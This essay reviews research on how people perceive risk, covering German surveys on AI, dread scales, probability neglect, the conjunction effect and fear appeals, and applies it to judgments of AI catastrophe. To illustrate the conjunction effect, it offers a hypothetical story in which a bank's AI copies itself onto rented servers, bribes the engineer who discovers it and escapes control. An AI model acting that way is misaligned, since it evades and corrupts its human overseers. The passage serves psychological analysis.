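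### Seventy-one things AI might do

The term "AI" covers several hazards. In *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020) therefore asked about specific functions in specific settings. In autumn 2019 they surveyed 891 members of a German online panel, most of them highly educated. Each person considered AI in one setting (medical treatment, hiring or lending) and rated, from 1 to 5, how threatening it would be for AI to recognise something (such as a disease), predict how it will develop, recommend what to do, or decide what to do.

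Respondents rated decision-making as the most threatening AI function in all three settings. In medicine, the average threat rating was about 2.4 for recommending a treatment and 3.8 for deciding on one, although both could involve the same disease and treatment. A single question about "medical AI" would not have shown this difference. Hiring decisions scored higher, at about 4.3, though a bad hiring decision is much less likely to be fatal than a bad medical one.

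Kieslich and colleagues also measured fear separately, by asking how afraid, frightened and anxious people felt. People who found the functions more threatening reported more fear, but the link for any one function was small. The small link fits the distinction between judging something a threat and being frightened of it. It may also reflect the difficulty of feeling much fear of a lending algorithm while filling in a questionnaire.

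A group at RWTH Aachen University in Germany has gone much further in splitting AI up. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". They recruited 1,100 people who roughly matched the German population in age, gender and education. Each person rated 15 statements chosen at random, so each statement got about 230 ratings. The questions used six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100:

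- how likely the development is
- how risky it would be for the person answering
- how useful it would be
- whether it would be positive or negative overall, which the researchers call its value

The average statement scored +35 for risk, −5 for usefulness and −20 for value. The researchers then tried to predict each statement's average value from its average risk and usefulness. In points on the converted scale, their equation is:

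value = 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × usefulness

For example, the statement that humans can no longer control AI scored 57.2 for risk and −23.8 for usefulness. From these scores, the equation predicts an average value rating of −44.3, close to the actual average of −45.8. Across all 71 statements, risk and usefulness explained 96.4% of the variance in value ratings.

This is an unusually good fit for psychology, partly because averaging over 230 people removes most of the noise. When the researchers instead compared people, using each person's average over the statements they had rated, the figure fell to about 82%. "Useful" and "positive" also mean nearly the same thing, so it isn't surprising that their averages correlate at .90. The survey also asked about harm to society, but the answers correlated so closely with those about personal risk (.93) that Brauner and colleagues left them out.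 People seem to have had one general impression of how good or bad a development was, and to have used it to answer several different questions.

The expected likelihood of a development was almost unrelated to its rated value, with a correlation of .05. Participants were told to assume that the development would come true when they rated its value, so they should have ignored its likelihood. The result is therefore no evidence of probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is.

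### Experts and the public

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, the same research group (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) put the 71 statements to 119 academics who work on AI, most of them in Germany, and compared them with the German public sample. "Expert" is a slightly generous word for these academics, since only 57 described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, and the rest as well informed or as having basic knowledge.

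On average, the academics saw less risk than the public (+19 against +35) and more usefulness (+15 against −5). They also thought the developments more likely (+25 against +13), but not the worst ones. These are the averages for some individual statements:

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Personal risk: public | Personal risk: experts | Value: public | Value: experts |
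|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 | −43 | −81 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 | −46 | −51 |
| knows everything about me | 44 | 35 | 61 | 74 | −47 | −63 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 | 91 | 68 | 78 | −66 | −92 |
| improves our health | 20 | 69 | 5 | −19 | 24 | 56 |

Only about 25 academics rated each statement, so any of their averages could easily be off by 20 points. The gap over AI destroying humanity is too large to dismiss on those grounds. Still, −76 is a position on a scale from "will not happen" to "will happen" and can't be converted into a probability. The question also covered only ten years. When other surveys asked AI researchers for the probability of extinction over longer periods, many gave answers well above zero.

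The first row of the table is very strange. Both groups saw less personal risk in AI destroying humanity than in AI knowing everything about them. They may have been allowing for how unlikely they thought extinction was, but that can't explain the ratings of value, where people were supposed to assume that it had happened. The public rated the destruction of humanity as less bad than AI supervising their private lives (−43 against −51), and even as less useless than AI creating valuable works of art (−29 against −38).

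These ratings are not good evidence that Germans mind extinction less than surveillance. Some people probably clicked through quickly, and others may avoid the ends of any scale. Some may have treated the statement about extinction as the plot of a film and not tried to imagine it. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that quick ratings of short statements capture feelings more than careful thought, and in this case it is unclear whether they capture feelings either. The ratings are probably more useful for comparing ordinary applications, such as medical diagnosis and hiring, than for measuring what people think of catastrophe.

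The researchers also conclude that experts give less weight to risk than the public does, but this depends on whether one compares people or developments. If two members of the public find AI equally useful but one sees it as 10 points riskier, that person's overall value for AI will be about 3.6 points lower. Between two academics, the difference would be only about 2 points. But when two developments are equally useful and one is 10 points riskier, academics rate the riskier one 4.8 points lower and the public rates it 5.0 points lower. Academics therefore penalised risky developments about as heavily as the public did, but those who saw AI in general as riskier than their colleagues did were not much more negative about it.

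Brauner and colleagues suggest that the public may worry more because of limited knowledge or negative portrayals of AI. Their data only slightly support the first explanation. In the public sample, people who felt more capable of understanding and using AI saw less risk, but the correlation was −.175, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in perceived risk. It's also possible that people who already like AI are more likely to make a career of it. The survey can't separate these explanations, and it can't show which group is right, because nobody yet knows how most of the 71 statements will turn out.

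### Germany and China

The third comparison is the weakest. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 52 people from Germany and 60 from China rated the same statements. The Chinese participants saw less risk than the Germans (+4 against +18) and more usefulness (+22 against +7), and they rated the statements much higher in overall value (+20 against −12). They also gave risk and usefulness about equal weight (−0.46 and 0.48), while the Germans gave usefulness about twice as much weight as risk (0.72 and −0.34).

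These differences could be cultural, but they could also reflect who took part. The researchers recruited people through their own social networks. Both groups were young and well educated, and the Chinese group had a much higher proportion of women. Every Chinese participant who rated misuse by criminals gave it the highest possible risk, but each statement got only about a dozen ratings per country.

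The German results depended heavily on who was sampled. Germans in the larger survey gave −20 for the likelihood of AI destroying humanity, while those in this one gave −54. That 34-point gap is larger than any of the average differences between the German and Chinese groups. Brauner and colleagues also gave everyone a standard questionnaire about general attitudes to AI, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. The study is therefore not a reliable measure of how much China as a whole dreads AI.

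### Where particular AI risks should fall

None of these studies puts a takeover by AI on the full set of psychometric scales next to nuclear power. But the scales are fairly concrete, so we can work out roughly where different AI risks ought to fall. These placements are inferences from the wording of the scales, not data:

| AI risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
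| Sudden takeover | Very high | High | Uncontrollable, deadly, involuntary; has never happened |
| Gradual handover of decisions | Middling | Very high | Voluntary at each step, perhaps no deaths; slow and hard to see |
| Pandemic from an AI-designed virus | Very high | Middling | Kills many who had no choice; people know what pandemics are |
| Crashes of driverless cars | Middling | Fairly low | Can kill, but few at a time; harm is immediate and visible |
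| Unfair automated hiring | Fairly low | High | Involuntary but not deadly; applicants rarely see how it works |

A sudden AI takeover is the scenario that most resembles nuclear power. It would probably score at the top of the scale that runs from killing one person at a time to killing large numbers at once, but so would a plane crash. A seven-point scale can't capture the difference between 200 deaths and eight billion, so a rating study could show that people put the two in the same category, but not whether they think extinction is far worse.

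Scores for unknown risk should also change over time. Generative AI probably scored high in Italy partly because it was new. As people get used to chatbots, their ratings of "AI" may move towards those of phishing or internet browsing. We would learn very little about takeover from that change, since a takeover would still be unprecedented.

The last two rows can be compared with real ratings, which don't fit the classic scales well. In the large German survey, the average rating of personal risk was +36 for AI driving cars and +58 for AI deciding on hiring, promotions and dismissals, even though driverless cars can kill people and hiring software usually can't. AI administering justice scored +65. Kieslich and colleagues similarly found that people rated hiring decisions as more threatening than medical ones.

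People may mind a machine having power over them more than they mind the chance of dying in an accident. The controllability scale would measure some of this concern, but none of the nine scales covers whether a decision is fair or can be appealed. Researchers designed the scales for hazards like pesticides and power mowers, which can injure people but don't make decisions about them.

If Slovic's pattern holds for AI, people should want stricter rules against a sudden takeover than against a gradual handover of decisions, even though either could be permanent. A survey could test this fairly cheaply by describing both to the same people and asking how strictly the government should regulate each. Nuclear power and hiring software would be worth including too, since the German ratings suggest that hiring software might be rated surprisingly badly.

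## Laboratory experiments on feeling and judged probability

Experimenters test whether dread makes a hazard seem riskier by changing what people feel or picture and seeing whether their judgments change. The experiments in this section are about electric shocks, arsenic, terrorism and other hazards, not about an AI catastrophe. Some measure how likely people think an event is, and others measure how risky they think a technology is or how much they would pay to avoid a harm. A feeling could change one of these without changing the others.

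### How news of benefits lowers judged risk

People who think a technology is very risky usually also think it has few benefits. In reality, riskier technologies often have greater benefits, since people have little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) reports that Alhakami and Slovic linked this mismatch in 1994 to people's general feelings about a technology. Someone who likes nuclear power, for example, finds it easy to believe that it is both useful and safe.

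Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, ran two experiments to test whether people rely on a general feeling to judge both risk and benefit. When people had to answer quickly, their ratings of the two became more strongly opposed, as one would expect if they were relying on such a feeling. The researchers also gave people information about only one of the two, such as the benefits of nuclear power, and found that ratings of the other changed.

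Efendic and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The participants rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a short text about the risk or the benefit of each, and rated both again. These were the average changes in the rating that the text was not about:

| What people read | Change in the other rating |
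|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk fell by 0.14 |

Reading only about a technology's benefits made it seem somewhat safer, but reading that its benefits were low did not make it seem more dangerous, perhaps because such arguments arouse little feeling. The text on natural gas, for example, explained that gas can't replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration.

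The replication shows that the effect is real but doesn't show that feelings cause it. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The German ratings of what AI might do raised the same suspicion, because people seemed to answer several questions from one general impression.

This effect could be especially misleading for AI, because the same ability can make a system both useful and dangerous. A system that can design medicines can probably help someone design a poison. News of a medical breakthrough should therefore slightly raise a reader's estimate of how much harm people could do with AI, but the affect heuristic predicts that the news will make AI seem safer.

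### Paying to avoid a shock

People can show probability neglect without misjudging a probability. They may know that the chance of something is 1% and still react much as they would to a chance of 99%.

In a well-known experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), people imagined that they were due to take part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome, and said how much they would pay to get out of it. For some, the outcome was a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". For others, it was losing $20. Sunstein (2002) reports the median answers, which look like this on a graph:

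```
Median payment
 $20 |
     |                                          C  ($18)
 $15 |
     |
 $10 |                                          S  ($10)
     |  S  ($7)
  $5 |
     |
     |  C  ($1)
  $0 +------------------------------------------------
        1%                                     99%
              Chance of the bad outcome

  S = electric shock      C = loss of $20
```

When the chance rose from 1% to 99%, people would pay $17 more to avoid the cash loss, but only $3 more to avoid the shock. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but the typical answer was $7, or 70 times as much.

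McGraw, Shafir and Todorov offer a rival explanation in *Valuing Money and Things* (2010). Someone facing a 1% chance of losing $20 can multiply the two and get 20 cents, but a shock has no dollar amount to multiply. People who can't easily combine "1%" with "painful" may name a price that seems reasonable for avoiding a shock, whatever the odds and however calm they feel.

Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, partly separated these explanations by having each person put a monetary value on the outcomes. For each of 12 side effects, such as fever or insomnia, forty students in Basel said how much more they would pay for a drug without it. They then chose between pairs of drugs and between matching pairs of lotteries. If a student had priced fever at 20 francs and insomnia at 25, a choice between a 15% chance of fever and a 10% chance of insomnia was matched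 with a choice between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

The students reversed their choice between a pair of drugs and the matching money pair 46% of the time. Some of this was probably inconsistency, since people often choose differently when they face the same question twice. But the students also picked the option with the better expected value less often for drugs (49%) than for money (61%). Many of their drug choices fitted a rule of comparing the worst outcomes and ignoring the probabilities. The difficulty of pricing a side effect could explain all of this only if the students didn't use the prices they had just given, which is quite possible.

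Experiments using real unpleasant outcomes have had conflicting results. In *Money does not stink*, people gambled with bad smells and with the sums they would have paid to avoid them. Probabilities affected their choices less when the outcomes were smells than when they were money. But in *A shocking experiment*, people who chose between lotteries of real electric shocks weighted probabilities about the same way as people in earlier studies had when the outcomes were money.

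In a companion experiment on attractive prizes, Rottenstreich and Hsee reported that people preferred an unexciting prize when they were sure to get it and an exciting one when the chance was small. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment in *Many Labs 2*, a large replication project. The difference was tiny (0.08 standard deviations) and in the opposite direction, and FORRT's entry on *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists the replication as a failure. This doesn't refute the shock result, but it is a reason not to rely on that result alone.

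### A cancer described in two ways

Sunstein's own experiment is a better test of whether emotion is responsible, because the harm was cancer in every condition and so was equally hard to price. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Half the groups read a plain description. The others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and would eat away at the internal organs. The average answers were:

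| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

A tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by about $123 (173%) with the plain description and about $108 (81%) with the gruesome one. The gap in percentages looks like probability neglect, but the dollar increases were similar, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The overall effect of the gruesome wording was not significant either.

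Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, describe a repeat of the experiment at Harvard that showed the pattern more clearly. The average rose from $59 to $241 with the plain description but only from $211 to $250 with the gruesome one. Some groups had as few as 13 people, though, so a handful of unusual answers could have produced this pattern.

The students were also quite insensitive to probability when the description had no gory details. A tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment only about threefold at Chicago and fourfold at Harvard. Sunstein cites an insurance study in which people would pay about the same premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Most people have no feel for such numbers, and ignoring the differences between them can be reasonable. Much of what looks like the effect of dread on policy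 demands may come from this difficulty with small probabilities.

Probability neglect can also lead people to treat a small risk as zero. Sunstein mentions a study in which people learned that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Ninety percent said they would not wear a seat belt, though they might take tens of thousands of trips in a lifetime. Someone who hears that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year could similarly round it down to zero, although at that rate the chance over 50 years is about 39%.

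The strongest result Sunstein reports is that outrage affected people's reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Researchers compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which people blame on a company or government, with reactions to radon, which seeps in naturally. Even when the risk was identical, people saw the nuclear waste as much more threatening and were more inclined to act. AI has identifiable makers, so in this respect it resembles nuclear waste more than radon.

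### Worry that ignores the odds

In the usual theories of choice, people work out how likely and how desirable each outcome is, combine the two, and choose. Loewenstein and colleagues hypothesize in *Risk as feelings* that emotion also affects the choice directly, and that it can respond to things like how vivid the outcome is.

Sunstein describes two of the experiments behind this idea. In one, people waited through a countdown to a possible electric shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly during the wait when the shock would be stronger, but not when it was more likely. In the other, people said how much they would pay for risky investments and how worried they would be about them. The probability of a loss affected how much they would pay but had little effect on how worried they would be.

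If AI works the same way, a survey that measures worry will say very little about what probability people have in mind.

### Fear and anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they seem to affect judgments of risk in opposite ways. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and avoided risky choices, while angry people gave optimistic estimates and took more risks. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. This was true both of people who were habitually fearful or angry and of people whom the researchers had made to feel that way.

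Their explanation is that each emotion comes with a view of the situation. A frightened person feels uncertain and not in control, while an angry person is usually sure who is to blame and feels able to do something about it. These impressions then affect judgments about unrelated things.

About two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues ran the experiment outside the laboratory, with a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. They used news material and a writing task to make some respondents more afraid of terrorism and others angrier about it. Fear raised people's estimates of various risks and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. Respondents on average gave themselves a 20.5% chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year, which was far too high, so the angry people's lower estimates were more accurate.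 Anger would have made estimates less accurate if people had been underestimating the danger.

Later work gives only partial support. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies with 780 Americans. They found the expected pattern for optimism in general, for good events and for ambiguous ones, but not for bad events, the category an AI catastrophe belongs to, or for choices between risky options. The review in Chambers (2024), *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, makes clear that these three studies measured how fearful or angry people habitually are, so they can't show how frightening people would affect their judgments.

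*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples and 9,544 people. Fear and anxiety were associated with taking fewer risks or giving higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of .22. In the experiments that induced fear, the average was about .15. Individual results ranged from −.52 to .84, and in a few studies frightened people took significantly more risks. Studies that produced more fear did not find larger effects, so a scarier presentation does not necessarily influence people more. In experiments with over 1,900 people, Alempaki and colleagues found that reminding people of good or bad experiences had no systematic effect on how much risk they would take.

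The fear in Wake and colleagues' analysis was also incidental, meaning that it was unrelated to the risk people were judging. A typical participant might recall a frightening memory and then choose between gambles. Someone frightened by a story about AI, however, would be judging the thing that frightened them. The effect on their judgment could well be larger, but it would be harder to tell how much came from the fear and how much from the information in the story.

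### Why a detailed story can seem likelier

Vivid details can raise a probability estimate even when they ought to lower it. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chance of events in the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be likelier than the first, because it is only one way for the first to happen. But the forecasters put the first at an average of 0.14% and the second at 0.47%.

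This is the conjunction effect. The invasion provides a reason for the break in relations, so the whole story seems more believable. The participants were professional forecasters, so familiarity with probability evidently does not fully protect people from the effect.

Here is how it could happen with AI:

- **Broad event:** By 2050, people permanently lose control of AI.
- **Detailed story:** By 2050, an AI system that trades for a bank copies itself onto rented servers, uses its profits to bribe the engineer who discovers it, and spreads until people permanently lose control of AI.

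Suppose a reader gives the broad event a 5% chance. The reader then finds each step of the story plausible, giving a 40% chance that such a system copies itself, a 50% chance that it then pays off whoever finds it, and a 50% chance that it then spreads beyond anyone's control. Multiplying these gives the story a 10% chance. The two answers contradict each other because the broad event includes the story and everything else that could go wrong.

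The reader has to change at least one estimate, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Perhaps 40% was far too high for the first step because the detail about a bank made that step feel more familiar than it should. Or perhaps 5% was too low because the reader had not thought of any particular way to lose control.

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, describes the second possibility more precisely. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, not events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is:

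P(A rather than B) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Splitting a description into its parts usually increases its total support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one stand out more. Suppose a reader's support is 1 for "AI takes over this century" and 9 for "AI does not take over". The judged probability of takeover is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The reader then considers sudden takeover, gradual handover and takeover by a group of AI systems separately, with supports of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. These add up to 2, so the judged probability rises to 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%, though the reader has learned no new facts.

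If someone also lists the ways a takeover might fail to happen (the systems stay too weak, developers make them safe, governments stop the dangerous projects), the support for "no takeover" might rise from 9 to 18, and the estimate would return to 10%. Books about doom and company brochures usually describe only one side in such detail.

Tversky and Koehler also showed that splitting an event into parts can make estimates either better or worse. Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%, which was closer to the true 92%. For unnatural causes, one group estimated 32%, while the separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%, which was further from the true figure of about 8%.

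Details can also lower an estimate. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) had people imagine catching an invented disease. Those given symptoms that were easy to picture, like headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who struggled to imagine an inflamed liver thought they were less likely to. Later researchers found that listing unusual examples of an event can make it seem less likely. A story about an AI takeover using microscopic robots might therefore reassure a reader who finds the robots absurd, even if the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on the robots.

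Sunstein's example of flight insurance shows that vividness can affect what people will pay. People offered more for insurance against losses from "terrorism" than against losses from any cause, which would include terrorism. This could be a conjunction effect, probability neglect or both, because the amount a person offers doesn't show what probability they had in mind.

### Stories about the reader's own life

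A story may have more effect if the reader is in it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments in which people wrote stories about themselves with the help of AI. Participants gave some facts about their lives, and the system used these to write an opening and suggest continuations as they typed. In the first experiment, 1,007 Americans wrote about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, 894 participants wrote about a cyberattack on satellites.

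Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a story written by experts, and the other used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much the personal stories raised two outcomes, in standard deviations:

| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, against the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
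| How close the risk feels, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for action, against the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for action, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

How close the danger felt changed by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but support for action changed much more in the second, so making a danger feel close does not reliably change what people want done about it. People who knew little about the topic generally changed more.

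The second experiment also allows a cleaner comparison with the expert story, because both stories were about a satellite attack. In the first, the expert story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, so the groups read about different events with opposite moods. A feeling of closeness is not a probability estimate, since someone who has just imagined their own city without satellite navigation could feel that the danger is close and still think an attack unlikely.

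Researchers could use the same method for AI by having people write about losing their own jobs to AI, or about a day when nobody could shut down an AI system. Extinction would be harder to write about, since participants could describe little of their own lives afterwards.

### When the numbers are too large to feel

Dread can also be too weak, because feeling tends to grow much more slowly than the number of victims, or to stop growing altogether. This tendency is called psychic numbing. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, explain it by distinguishing two ways of deciding what something is worth. People who calculate take account of quantity, while people who go by feeling respond to whether there is something to care about and hardly notice how much of it there is.

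In one experiment, students said how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. When dots represented the pandas, the average donation was about $12 for one and $22 for four. When the students saw cute pictures instead, the average was about $19 whether they were saving one panda or four, so the number of pandas made almost no difference. A frightening image of AI might similarly make people care about the danger without making them care more about eight billion deaths than about eight thousand.

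The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that people give more to one identified victim than to large numbers of anonymous ones. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported in 2007 that people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about a hungry girl called Rokia, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study in 2023 with about a thousand people and found no support for the effect.

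Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) provide the most relevant evidence on extinction. They surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, asking them to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most thought the difference between the first two was greater than the difference between the last two. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term future. The first difference is the death of 80% of the population and the second is the death of the other 20%, so people may have been comparing deaths and overlooking everyone who would never live. They may have failed to feel the loss of future generations, or they may have thought about it and concluded that people who never exist lose nothing.

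### What should carry over to AI

The conjunction effect should carry over best to judgments of AI risk, because it depends on the structure of the descriptions and the forecasters who made the error were also judging an event that had not happened before. However, one known remedy may not be available. Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people made the error when they thought about how many of 100 actual people fitted each description. To count AI takeovers in a hundred similar worlds, people would have to imagine those worlds, which relies on the same imagination that caused the error.

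The effect of benefits on judged risk is also a good candidate to apply to AI, since it replicated in a large sample and for three quite different technologies. It would probably be stronger for people who have no settled opinion about AI.

Probability neglect is harder to apply to AI risk because there is no agreed probability to neglect. In the shock and arsenic experiments, the researchers stated the probability, and people gave it too little weight. Someone who supports a ban on superintelligent AI whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 20% may be ignoring the probability, or may think 1% is enough to justify a ban. That view is reasonable when the outcome is extinction, though it would be strange for a mild electric shock.

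There is little evidence that feelings matter more when nobody knows the odds, even though people then have less else to go on. Wake and colleagues found that the relationship between fear and caution was not significantly stronger in tasks with unknown odds than in tasks with known ones. However, laboratory tasks with unknown odds usually involve a balloon that bursts after some number of pumps, so participants can learn about the odds by bursting a few.

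The fear experiments suggest a rough size for the effect. A correlation of .15 between induced fear and risk judgments corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between frightened and calm people. If answers to a question about AI catastrophe have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, frightened respondents would average about 6 points higher than calm ones. That would matter in a poll, but it is far too small to explain why LeCun says less than 0.01% and Yampolskiy says 99.9%. Years of worrying about AI could have a much larger effect than a few minutes in a laboratory, but researchers can't randomly assign people to years of worry.

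## Fear appeals: theory and results from outside AI

A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade people by making them afraid of a threat. Health campaigns use fear appeals to get people to stop smoking, use condoms or accept vaccines, and researchers have tested them since the 1950s. Researchers usually count a message as effective if it moves people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the direction it recommends, and most studies don't measure how likely people think the danger is. The studies can therefore help predict whether frightening messages would win support for AI policy, but not whether the audience would end up with accurate beliefs.

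### The extended parallel process model

Fear appeals seem to persuade some people and make others ignore the danger. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation in 1992, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, called the extended parallel process model. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, applied it to technological hazards such as nuclear power. It describes what a person does on meeting a frightening message:

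1. The person judges the threat, meaning how bad it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they go no further.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they are able to take it. If the message doesn't cover this, they rely on what they already believe.
3. If they think they can avert the threat, they try to. Someone worried about skin cancer starts wearing sunscreen. Witte calls this danger control.
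4. If they think they can't avert it, they try to feel less afraid instead. They avoid the subject, decide that the danger is exaggerated, or resent the message as manipulative. Witte calls this fear control.

Perceived threat therefore determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they deal with the danger or with their fear. This gives four cases:

| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Predicted response | Witte's example |
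|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Acts to reduce the danger | Aviation |
| High | Low | Manages the fear through denial, avoidance or resentment | Nuclear reactor accidents |
| Low | High | Little or none | Bicycles |
| Low | Low | Little or none | Water fluoridation |

The examples come from Slovic's map of hazards. Witte treats dread risk as a rough guide to perceived threat, and unknown risk as a sign of low perceived efficacy, since people rarely know how to protect themselves from something they don't understand. Witte admits that the fit is imperfect. For example, airline passengers can do nothing about a failing engine, but they fly anyway because pilots, engineers and inspectors can. The efficacy in this case belongs mostly to institutions.

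People may ignore a warning when the threat seems low to them. In 1988, US officials announced that 80 million households should test for radon. The tests were simple and cheap, but the public mostly ignored the advice. People underestimated how serious radon was and thought their own homes had less of it than average. Those who thought they had a serious problem at home were more inclined to test.

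In Witte's model, the critical point is where perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy. The model predicts that someone with moderate confidence in a remedy will try harder as the threat grows, then suddenly give up once it passes this point. To find out which side of the point people are on, Witte subtracts their threat score from their efficacy score. In one hypothetical example, a person scores 22 on threat and 7 on efficacy. The difference is −15, so the model predicts fear control. If the efficacy score were 23, the difference would be +1 and the model would predict danger control.

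This formula can't show whether an audience as a whole has passed the critical point. Witte first standardises both scores, so each one shows only how a person compares with others in the same study. About half the participants will then come out negative, even if nearly everyone feels able to cope. In Witte's two pilot studies of AIDS prevention, 20 people scored positive and 19 negative in one study, and 78 and 67 in the other. The formula may still pick out the people closest to giving up.

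### Do fear appeals work?

On average, fear appeals move people toward the recommended position, though the effect is modest. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one, a neutral one or none. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations. In a randomly chosen pair with one person from each group, the person who saw the more frightening message would be closer to the recommended position about 58% of the time.

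Some kinds of message did better than others:

| Kind of message | Average effect | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Includes a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 92 |
| Includes no such statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends a single action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |
| Text | 0.36 | 93 |
| Pictures or video | 0.20 | 73 |

The difference between text and pictures could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that frightening pictures persuade better than words. In the 21 samples that included at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones (difference of −0.05, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.24). If this holds for AI, adding a monster to an already alarming message would help little, though the interval allows for a modest gain or loss.

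Messages that stressed only how severe a threat was changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Those that also stressed that the threat could affect the reader changed behaviour as well.

Many practitioners believe that a fear appeal without a remedy can backfire, and ORAU's short guide to the theory, *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, gives the same warning. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no backfire on average for any type of message, audience or recommended action they examined. Messages without an efficacy statement had a weaker effect, but it was still positive. Effects in individual samples ranged from −1.57 to 3.01, and many samples were small, so some messages may have backfired with some audiences.

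The average is also weaker evidence about AI than about health. A message can frighten people without saying how to avoid the danger and still not leave them feeling helpless, because most already know that they can wear a seat belt or get a vaccine. Most people have no similar beliefs about how to prevent an AI takeover, so a frightening message that offers no remedy might be less effective for AI than it was for health.

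The meta-analysis also does not show that fear is what persuades people. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of fear. In those, the more frightening messages raised fear by one standard deviation on average. But frightening messages can also arouse disgust or anger, and a message with more information about the danger often gives people more reasons to act.

### The dispute over efficacy

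The larger effect of messages with efficacy statements has two possible explanations. If a leaflet with a frightening picture and a clinic's phone number gets more people vaccinated than no leaflet, the picture may have made people want the vaccine, or the phone number might have worked just as well without the picture. To separate these explanations, a study needs four groups: one that gets both the threat and the remedy, one that gets only the threat, one that gets only the remedy, and one that gets neither.

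*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) found only six studies that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In those studies, threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high, as Witte's model predicts. This result is less encouraging for campaigners than that of Tannenbaum and colleagues, who included many more studies but counted attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour.

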